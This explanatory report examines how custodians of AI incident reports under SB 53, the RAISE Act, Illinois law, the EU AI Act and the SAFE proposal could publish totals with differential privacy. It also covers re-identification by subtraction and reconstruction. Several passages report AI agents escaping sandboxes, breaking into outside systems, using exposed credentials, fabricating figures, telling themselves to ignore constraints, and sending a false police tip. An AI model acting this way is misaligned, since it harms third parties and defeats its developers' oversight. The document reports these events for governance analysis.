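# Publishing AI incident and near-miss statistics with differential privacy

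## What do AI developers report about incidents, and who sees it?

AI incident reporting means telling a government office or an industry body when an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. Other industries have long reported incidents. In American aviation, pilots and others send confidential accounts of dangerous moments to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where analysts look for patterns the whole industry can learn from. The practice is new for AI developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. California has required reports since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, the European Union has its own rules, and a group of technology companies has proposed a voluntary exchange.

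The three state laws keep individual reports confidential but also require a yearly report of totals with the names removed. These aims can conflict because few companies train models at this level, and a reader who knows the field may be able to work out which company a number refers to. Differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated random noise to published figures, puts a mathematical limit on what such a reader can learn. Whether it suits AI incident reports depends first on which events developers must report, who receives the reports, and what the recipients publish.

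### Incidents, near misses and totals

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or met a legal threshold for reporting. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In one incident in late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). If the models had probed Hugging Face's systems but failed to get in, it would have been a near miss.

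The custodian is the body that holds the raw reports and decides what to release from them. In California, this is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). An aggregate statistic is a number computed from many reports, such as the yearly count of incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives that count as 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

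Sources disagree on whether an "incident" includes a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that policy definitions, such as those of the OECD and the EU, mostly require actual harm, while broader definitions include potential harm. The AI Incident Database uses a broader definition that includes "near harm" events, so its total of 362 will not be comparable with a future government total, even if both count "incidents".

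Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question when a single incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many. Several cases from the summer of 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Hugging Face was one of several organizations that OpenAI's models hacked, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news outlet, and Constantin describes a breakout by OpenAI's agents that went on for months before the Hugging Face intrusion. One company could reasonably report all of this as a single incident, while another could report one incident per victim. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs, which a custodian might enter as nineteen incidents or as ten. The counting rule matters for a published total because it determines how much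 one developer can change the number, and therefore how much noise is needed to hide that developer.

### California's SB 53, step by step

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, was the first law of its kind in the United States. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The event that triggers a report is a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which has four branches:

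- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model uses deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

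New York and Illinois share California's narrow definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

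The reporting rules themselves are in section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full. Cal OES must provide a channel through which developers, and members of the public, can report a critical safety incident. A report has four fields:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a short and plain statement describing it
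4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model, meaning use inside the company

The required fields support only a few statistics. The custodian can count incidents by date, by the branch of the definition they fall under, and by whether they involved internal use. No required field covers cause, severity or affected parties, so anyone who wants statistics on those will have to read the short statements and classify them by hand, or Cal OES will have to ask for more than the minimum.

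Developers must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency. Developers can file an amended report when they learn more. The law encourages them to report incidents involving less powerful models but doesn't require it. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional.

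Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports that relate to internal use. The Attorney General or Cal OES may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, but the decision remains theirs. Journalists and competitors cannot get the reports through a state records request, because the section exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act. Federal law governs access to any copy held by a federal agency.

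The public may eventually see the yearly report. Beginning January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous one. It must leave out anything that other laws prohibit or that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The records exemption covers the individual filings but does not mention the yearly report.

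The section doesn't define "anonymized" or specify a method for achieving it. Cal OES could just delete the names, or it could withhold small counts, publish ranges, or add noise. Differential privacy is allowed but not required.

The rules will make the totals hard to read as a trend even before anyone adds noise. The report covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, and since reviews of public reports are optional, the figure could rise or fall with the office's workload. Cal OES may also designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then comply with California law by following the federal rules, even if they don't require any report to California. If Cal OES uses this power, some incidents may drop out of the state's total partway through the series. New York has a similar provision but avoids this problem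 by requiring developers to send it copies of their federal reports.

As of early December 2026, Cal OES's first yearly report was not yet due. The phrase "beginning January 1, 2027" leaves some doubt about whether Cal OES has to finish the report on that day or during that year. In May 2026, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* web page had a link to the filing portal and instructions on what to submit, but no figures on how many reports had been filed.

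### Why the Hugging Face intrusion did not count

The best-known test of the threshold in California's law is the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion. The state's position was that the intrusion did not meet the threshold, Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it without any legal duty to. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and Constantin writes that none of these events triggered the law.

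The wording of the definition suggests why, although this is a reading of the statute and not the state's own explanation. The branches on stolen weights and loss of control require death or injury, and the press accounts describe neither. Nothing in the accounts suggests damage near $1 billion either, so no catastrophic risk had materialized. The deception branch requires no injury and comes closest to the facts. It does require deceptive techniques aimed at the developer, an event outside a test designed to elicit them, and a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk. If an official found any one of these missing, the branch would not apply. OpenAI was testing the models at the time, but it is open to argument whether it had designed the test to bring out deception or some other ability, and whether the event demonstrated the required increase in catastrophic risk.

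Gomez and others (2026), as summarized by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found gaps of this kind in the legal texts: no duty to report near misses, and no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. Sidhu and colleagues point out, however, that the deception branch covers events in which nobody has yet been harmed. The two readings are compatible because California requires reports of only this one narrow kind of near miss.

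OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. It wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Its proposed definition includes "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", the definition would naturally be read to include near misses as well as successful intrusions.

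The state's own proposals followed on November 18. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists recommendations that the Government Operations Agency developed with outside experts and Cal OES. California would expand safety incident reporting, set baseline safety standards itself, and require independent testing through training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency or cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

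These are recommendations, and SB 53's definition applies until the Legislature changes it. The announcement gives no new reporting threshold, but it refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Under the current definition, a year with dozens of such escapes could produce a California total at or near zero. A wider definition would make that total large enough to show some pattern, but it would also put on file much more information that developers want to keep confidential.

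In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. They expect that California will need to do more to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. For anyone planning to publish statistics, incomplete reporting is probably a more basic problem than the noise added for privacy. Carefully added noise can preserve most of the information in a good total, but no publication method can recover incidents that developers never had to report.

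### New York, Illinois, the EU and the SAFE proposal

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident and the four fields of its incident report. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, supports required disclosure as a sensible starting point because detailed technical rules would soon fall behind the technology.

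The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe that it did. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A large developer (one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If the office sends a copy of a report to another governmental entity, that copy stays exempt from the state's records law.

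The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same 72-hour limit and maximum penalties, but it requires each report to go to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance*. MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*, written before the signing, gave January 1, 2027 as the effective date. The emergency management agency must also publish a list of the large developers that have registered with it. This affects confidentiality because readers of the agency's anonymized totals will know the biggest companies that could have contributed to them.

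An incident with a widely used model could fall under all three laws. The developer would then report it in three states, on different deadlines, and each state's custodian would count it in a separate yearly total. None of the laws requires the custodians to coordinate what they publish.

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition of a "serious incident" as a malfunction or other event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have 2 days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days to report a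 death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. Article 55 requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out what those reports should contain and when they are due.

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2, 2026. The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 too, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing their main requirements, in many cases until December 2027. For the date that applies to a particular kind of system, the Act's current consolidated text is a better source than older guides, which will often be wrong.

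The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), by contrast, would have no legal force. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations. Contributors from organizations including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat drafted the proposal, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened it for comment on August 4, 2026. Its stated model is NASA's aviation reporting system. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring control failures, and write guidance based on them. It would be governed independently so that no vendor controls the findings.

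Under the draft rules described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report when an AI system accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts and logs of the agent's actions. An initial confidential report would be due within four business days, a public factual report within 30 days "when appropriate", and an update on repairs within 90 days. Because "[i]ntent does not determine whether an event is reportable", a company would have to report an event even if it thought the target was simulated.

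The Hugging Face intrusion fits these rules almost exactly, so it would be reportable to SAFE but not to California. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance when Cybersecurity Dive covered the proposal, and SAFE offers no safe harbor (legal protection for companies that disclose something damaging). An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. That is encouraging, but Nvidia helped write the draft.

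| Regime | What developers report | To whom, and how fast | Do near misses count? | What comes out | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Cal OES, 15 days; a suitable authority, 24 hours if life is at risk | Only deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Yearly anonymized totals, from January 1, 2027 | Counsel Stack |
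| New York, RAISE Act | Same definition | Office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | As in California | Yearly anonymized totals, from January 1, 2028 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois | Same definition | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | As in California | Yearly anonymized totals, the first by January 1, 2029; list of registered large developers | Illinois General Assembly |
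| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority, 2 to 15 days | No | No yearly public total under the article | Sidhu and colleagues |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | European AI Office, on the code's deadlines | No separate duty | No yearly public total under the article | The Act and the code |
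| SAFE (proposed) | Unauthorized access, breaches of confidential data, continued probing | The exchange, four business days | Yes, certain ones | Members' factual reports where appropriate; shared guidance | Axios |

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and near-miss sharing.

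The near-miss column matters most for statistics because near misses tend to outnumber serious harms, so their total is more likely to be big enough to show a trend. SAFE is the only arrangement in the table that would collect near misses broadly, but it is also the one with no stated plan to publish totals. The Linux Foundation describes guidance, tests and detection rules, and does not mention counts. If members publish factual reports of their incidents under their own names, adding noise to a later total cannot make those incidents secret again. The noise could still protect near misses and incidents for which a public report was not "appropriate".

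### Three audiences for the same reports

Adding noise to published statistics takes no information away from a regulator that receives the exact reports. Cal OES, the offices in New York and Illinois, and the European AI Office all know which developer filed each report and can count the filings themselves. Cal OES can check its original records to see whether deceptive behavior is becoming more common, even if its yearly report contains noise. The objection that differential privacy would deprive regulators of information is therefore mistaken for any regime with mandatory reports.

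The concern about noise has more force for a regulator that sees only statistics from an exchange. SAFE would invite government agencies to take part as "non-controlling observers". If observers could read the confidential reports, they would be in much the same position as Cal OES. If they received only totals, any noise in the totals would limit what the agency could know, because it would have no exact records to consult. The same would hold for an agency that relied on figures from the information exchange that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs for its members.

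The public sees only what others choose or are required to release. The public includes researchers and journalists who would use the figures to study trends, as well as competitors, investors and litigants from whom a developer wants to keep its record. Noise blurs the figures equally for all of them. California's lawmakers receive the anonymized report every year by right, but they see the reports behind it only if the Attorney General or Cal OES decides to send them.

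## Why can totals without names still reveal a developer?

California's yearly report on critical safety incidents will leave out names, but readers may still be able to identify a developer from what they already know. Leaving out names works fairly well in a table of a million people, because many of them could fit any given row. It protects AI companies much less, because only a handful could have filed a report and they describe many of their incidents on their own websites. The public may therefore learn which AI models pose a threat, although CalMatters, a news outlet, expects that it won't.

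In this example, six developers, A to F, report to one custodian. The figures in the tables are invented, but the arithmetic would work the same way on real ones.

### A cell can match an event in the news

By October 2026, outsiders knew a lot about particular incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes each of the six cases OpenAI released in September under a voluntary disclosure framework. In one case, a model in training left notes 27 times telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. In another, a model used exposed credentials without authorization while looking for earnings figures in a California county, then made up the figures when it couldn't find them. Sometimes outsiders know first, as when researchers and journalists reported before OpenAI did that its agents had taken over a German wiki page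 as a message board.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. For one of them, it gives the month (January 2026) and the model (an early version of Claude Opus 4.6). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, added a set of less severe cases. This time Anthropic did not name the affected organizations, partly because they had asked it not to.

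Two of the names came out the same day. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department official, an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. Philadelphia police confirmed that they had received a false tip about an unsolved murder, and *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) gives the time as 11:27 p.m. on July 18. Nobody had to break any anonymization, because the affected organizations knew about the incidents and disclosed them. A custodian of incident reports would have no control over what such organizations disclose.

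Suppose a custodian with a much broader definition than California's had published the table below for 2026. Any link between its rows and the real events is hypothetical.

| Type of incident | Incidents | Still under investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized access to an outside system | 6 | 2 |
| False information sent to a police force | 1 | 1 |
| Model left itself notes to ignore its constraints | 27 | 0 |

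A reader would match the single police case to the tip in Philadelphia and identify the row as Anthropic's. They would learn nothing new about the event, but they would learn from the last column that the custodian has an open investigation into Anthropic.

The cell of 27 is no safer than the cell of one. If the custodian counted every note as an incident, anyone who remembered OpenAI's figure would recognize the 27. A zero can also be informative, because it shows that the custodian counted none of the cases in the news.

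This kind of matching will probably get easier. Curi and colleagues reported that after Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and told Anthropic it expected full transparency to the public. The statement didn't specify penalties, but if companies comply, readers will have many more public accounts to compare with a table.

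### A developer can subtract its own count

A competitor also has something that no journalist has, which is its own exact count. Developer A could use it like this:

| Type of incident | Published total | A's own count | Left for B to F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized access | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deception of the developer | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The unauthorized access row gives A only a combined figure for its five rivals. The loss of control row shows that exactly one rival had one incident, and A may be able to guess which rival from the trade press. The deception row reveals the most, because A can work out with one subtraction that none of its five rivals reported any deception. A then knows that it is either the only company with the problem or the only one reporting it.

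Developers that share their counts with each other can subtract more from the total. If A, B, C and D pooled their counts, the remainder would be the combined count for E and F, which would do little to hide either one's count. An outsider can also subtract the count of any developer that publishes a complete count of its own incidents, so each developer that does this makes it a bit easier to work out the counts of those that don't.

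### Two tables can differ by one company

Suppose one state publishes a total for all six developers, and another publishes a total for only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which leaves out F.

| Table | Developers covered | Near misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First state | A to F | 31 |
| Second state | A to E | 27 |

A reader can learn little about F from either figure alone, but can subtract one from the other to find that F reported four near misses. This assumes that both states count the same events by the same rules. Their rules might differ enough to make the result inexact, but a custodian can't rely on that.

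American employment statistics have the same weakness. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) has 54 data owners, including the states and the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, and each can publish its own figures. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* that a reader could combine a federal release with one state's release to undo the protection of another state's data. They describe this as feasible but don't report a case of it.

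Two editions of the same table can also differ by one company's incident. Anthropic disclosed three of its unauthorized access cases on July 30, 2026. In August it found the January case, in transcripts its earlier search had missed. Suppose a custodian had published monthly counts in July and a corrected edition in the fall. The January count would have risen by one, and anyone who had read Anthropic's September account would have known whose incident it was. Corrections like this will be common if developers keep finding old incidents in their logs.

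### Many totals can be solved together

The last method, reconstruction, treats published figures as equations and solves for the records behind them. Suppose the custodian publishes how many developers reported at least one loss of control, broken down by company features that anyone can look up.

| Group | Members | Developers that reported a loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All developers | A, B, C, D, E, F | 3 |
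| Release their models' weights | A, B, C | 2 |
| Own their data centers | A, D, E | 2 |
| Sell to the military | C, D, F | 2 |

Together, the four totals reveal whether each of the six developers reported a loss of control, though no single row does. The totals for the three smaller groups add up to 6, and this sum counts A, C and D twice because each belongs to two groups. Subtracting the overall total of 3, which counts everyone once, leaves 3 for A, C and D together. All three must therefore have reported a loss of control. Since only three developers did, B, E and F did not.

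Adding a small error to each figure does not prevent this if the custodian publishes many figures, as Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003. In their model, a database holds *n* yes-or-no records, and an attacker asks how many records in a randomly chosen subset are "yes". If every answer has an error much smaller than the square root of *n*, the attacker can recover nearly all the records after roughly *n*(log *n*)² questions, with a practical amount of computing. To do this, the attacker finds a set of records that matches every answer to within the allowed error. A set with many wrong records would almost certainly miss at least one answer by more than that.

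The square root of 10,000 is 100, so for a database of 10,000 records, errors of 5 or 10 would offer little protection. The theorem describes what happens as databases grow, so it doesn't give a safe amount of error for six companies. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* cites a textbook's summary of the general lesson: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

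The US Census Bureau tried to reconstruct individual records from its own published statistics. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used 34 of the 180 sets of tables from the 2010 census. They wrote each published count as a sum over unknown records and had software search for records that fit. Each record gave a person's census block (the smallest area in the tables), sex, age, race and ethnicity. For one Alabama block with 16 residents, only one list of 16 records fits the tables. When the researchers grouped ages into 38 bands, only one list fit for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker could confirm this without any confidential data.

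Critics disputed both the reconstruction and what it implied. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each attaches different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues had started looking into a similar concern in early 2019 by calculating how far any two solutions could differ. They found that solutions could not differ at all in those 70% of blocks, and could differ in at most 20.1% of records nationwide. The objection therefore fails for the 97 million, though it has some merit elsewhere. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) faults the bureau's work for a lack of rigor, but it also shows that simple arithmetic on a few tables can reconstruct most blocks. However, the bureau had swapped some households between areas before making the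 tables, so even a perfect reconstruction recovers the swapped file rather than people's original answers.

The bigger dispute is about whether the attack identifies people. When the researchers matched their reconstruction to names from commercial databases, they got race and ethnicity right for 41.2% of the matches. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity in each block was right for 45.9%. Critics took such comparisons as evidence that the attack was no better than guessing. The bureau replied that guessing fails for the people who need protection. In a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, guessing that everyone is white is right 90% of the time but always wrong about the Asian resident. Among 3.4 million people who stood out from their neighbors in this way and lived in blocks that were reconstructed exactly, the attack was right 95% of the time.

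I find no reason to doubt that figure, but evidence of attacks by actual outsiders is thin.

 

*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, notes no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. The review *Anonymization* found no other successful attack of this type on real, predefined summary statistics.

A custodian of incident data would publish perhaps a few dozen figures, compared with billions for the census, so an attacker would have far fewer equations. But the attacker would also have far fewer unknowns, and would not need a commercial database to attach names, because the companies and the groups they belong to are public knowledge. Reconstruction is therefore a serious risk mainly if the custodian publishes many overlapping breakdowns, while matching and subtraction need only one or two tables.

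### What would suppression leave?

Statistical agencies usually deal with these risks by leaving some figures out, which is called suppression. The simplest rule is a minimum cell size, under which the agency withholds any total with fewer than, say, three contributors. If a total had only two, each could subtract its own figure and get the other's exactly. For incident reports, the custodian would have to count developers rather than incidents, because 27 incidents from one company still have a single contributor. The rule also does little against reconstruction. Every group in the loss of control table has at least three members, so the rule would withhold none of its totals.

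A total can have many contributors and still expose one of them, if that one is much larger than the rest. Agencies use the p-percent rule to prevent this. They subtract the two largest contributions from the total, and withhold the total if the remainder is less than *p* percent of the largest contribution. The second-largest contributor is the best-placed attacker, because subtracting its own figure from the total gives it the tightest upper limit on the largest contribution. That limit is too high by the amount of the remainder.

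Here is the rule with *p* set to 15, for six developers' near misses:

| Type of near miss | Counts for A, B, C, D, E, F | Total | Total minus A and B | 15% of A's count | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized access | 40, 10, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 54 | 4 | 6 | Withhold |
| Deception of the developer | 6, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 | 20 | 9 | 0.9 | Publish |
| False submissions | 3, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.45 | Withhold |
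| All types | 49, 17, 6, 4, 2, 1 | 79 | 13 | 7.35 | Publish |

For unauthorized access, B could subtract its own 10 from the total of 54 and conclude that A had at most 44. A actually had 40, so B's estimate would be only 10% too high, less than the 15% minimum the rule requires.

Withholding only the two rows that fail is not enough, because anyone can subtract the 20 deception cases from the total of 79 and learn that the missing rows add up to 59. A accounts for 43 of those, B for 12 and the others for 4. This combined figure also fails the rule, since 4 is less than 15% of 43. The custodian must therefore also withhold either the 20 or the 79, even though each would have been safe by itself. This step is called complementary suppression, and it leaves only one of the table's four totals to publish.

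Even the QCEW, which covers more than 10 million establishments, loses about 60% of its roughly 3.6 million statistics to suppression, according to Webb and colleagues. They add that suppression protects only against a weak attacker, who can do linear algebra but has no outside information. A rival AI company is a stronger attacker because it can also use news reports.

Suppression can also hide a drop in incidents. If A's unauthorized access cases fell from 40 to 20 the next year and nothing else changed, that row would pass the rule, because the remainder of 4 would exceed 15% of 20. Readers would see a blank one year and 34 the next, so they could not tell that the total had fallen from 54.

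## What does differential privacy promise, and what does it leave unprotected?

A custodian that withholds figures has to guess what its readers already know, and a rival developer may know more than the custodian expects. With differential privacy, the custodian doesn't have to guess, because the method limits what a reader can learn about one record even if the reader knows all the others.

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, calling it "ε-indistinguishability". The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection.

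### The definition

Take two versions of the custodian's file that are identical except that one contains an extra incident. Two such files are neighbors. A publication method is differentially private if every result it could produce is almost as likely with one file as with its neighbor. In symbols:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here M is the publication method, D and D′ are any two neighboring files, S is any set of results, and e is about 2.718. The condition must hold in both directions, so the extra incident can't make a result much more or much less likely. At epsilon 1, the incident can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 2.72. At epsilon 0, it couldn't change the probability at all, but then the published figures wouldn't depend on the file.

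The probabilities in the formula come only from the noise. A method without randomness, such as suppression or ordinary rounding, can't meet the definition unless it ignores the data. Any file can be turned into a very different one by changing one record at a time. If the published results for the two files differ, the result must change at some step, and a reader who knows every record except the one changed at that step can work out the missing record.

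The guarantee holds whatever the reader already knows. In an updated version of the paper, Dwork and colleagues (2017) point out that it holds even for someone who has both candidate files and only needs to decide which is real. A custodian therefore doesn't have to track the news or what developers tell each other.

### Adding noise to one count

The noise has to be large enough to hide one record, so the custodian first works out the sensitivity, which is the most that one protected record can change the statistic. A count of incidents has a sensitivity of 1, because adding or removing one incident changes the count by 1. The usual method, the Laplace mechanism, then draws noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides. The scale of the noise, which sets how far it spreads, is the sensitivity divided by epsilon.

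Suppose the true count of unauthorized access incidents is 9 and the custodian chooses epsilon 1. The scale is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. To draw the noise, the custodian can use a formula that Kenthapadi and Tran (2018), in *PriPeARL*, describe for LinkedIn's advertising statistics. It starts from a random fraction *p* between 0 and 1:

noise = −scale × sign(*p* − 0.5) × ln(1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|)

If *p* is 0.83, the last term is ln(0.34), or −1.08. The noise is therefore +1.08, and the custodian publishes 10.08, or 10 after rounding.

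Suppose a reader already knows about eight of these incidents and wants to know whether there was a ninth. The noise in the published figure of 10.08 must be 1.08 if there was a ninth and 2.08 if there wasn't. At this scale, noise becomes 2.72 times less likely with each further unit from zero, so the figure favors a ninth incident by 2.72 to 1, the most that epsilon 1 allows. If *p* had been 0.2, the noise would have been −0.92 and the published figure 8.08, and the reader would have leaned toward the wrong answer.

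About 95% of draws fall within three times the scale. The standard deviation of this noise is 1.41 times the scale. The 2006 paper incorrectly gives it as equal to the scale, so errors calculated from that figure will be too small.

### What epsilon means for an outsider's beliefs

Epsilon is easier to judge as a limit on what an outsider can come to believe. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain incident is in the file, or odds of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing a published figure multiplies these odds by how many times likelier the figure is with the incident in the file than without it. Differential privacy limits this multiplier to e^ε, so at epsilon 1 the odds can rise to at most about 2.72 to 1, or a probability of about 73%.

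| Epsilon | Largest change in a result's probability | Noise scale for one count | 95% of noise falls within | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 10 | ±30 | about 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 1 | ±3 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 0.33 | ±1 | 95% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 0.1 | ±0.3 | 99.995% |

These percentages depend on how strongly the outsider already suspects an incident. At epsilon 1, a suspicion of 10% can rise to at most 23%, and one of 90% to at most 96%. An outsider who has seen press coverage of an incident may be certain of it before the custodian publishes anything.

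The mathematics doesn't determine which epsilon is acceptable. Dwork and colleagues call epsilon "a parameter chosen by policy". In a public draft of guidelines for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Near and Darais (2023) described a consensus that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. They were less sure about larger values. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that values near the top of this range don't always give meaningful privacy, although they may in some settings. NIST issued the final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. NIST says this version uses more precise language, but Gary Howarth, one of its authors, still sees "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

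Küchler, Viand and colleagues (2025) write in *DPolicy*, a study of how organizations manage many releases, that at epsilon 7 or above the guarantee no longer meaningfully limits the worst-case attacker, who knows everything except the record in question. Such an attacker is unrealistic for a national census, but much less so for an industry with a handful of developers, some of which publish accounts of their own incidents. A custodian of AI incident reports therefore has good reason to keep epsilon near the low end of the range.

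### Protecting an incident or protecting a developer

Two custodians can both promise epsilon 1 yet offer very different protection, because the promise depends on how they define neighboring files. Neighboring files differ by one incident under incident-level protection, and by everything one developer reported under developer-level protection. Near and Darais consider this definition more important in many ways than epsilon.

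Suppose Developer A reported ten of the fifteen incidents in a file, and the custodian publishes the total with incident-level protection at epsilon 1. Removing A from the file means removing ten incidents. Each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 2.72, so ten removals can change it by a factor of up to 2.72^10, or about 22,000. Epsilon for A's record as a whole is therefore 10. This rule, that epsilon grows in proportion to the number of records, is called group privacy. An outsider who thought it equally likely that A had reported these ten incidents or none could become 99.995% sure which was true.

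The size of the noise shows why the promise gives A almost no protection. A competitor that knows about the other five incidents will see a published total near 15. If A had reported nothing, the noise would have had to be about +10. Noise of +10 or more occurs about once in 44,000 draws, so the competitor can safely ignore that possibility. It still can't tell whether A reported nine incidents or ten, but A probably cares more about hiding that it had many.

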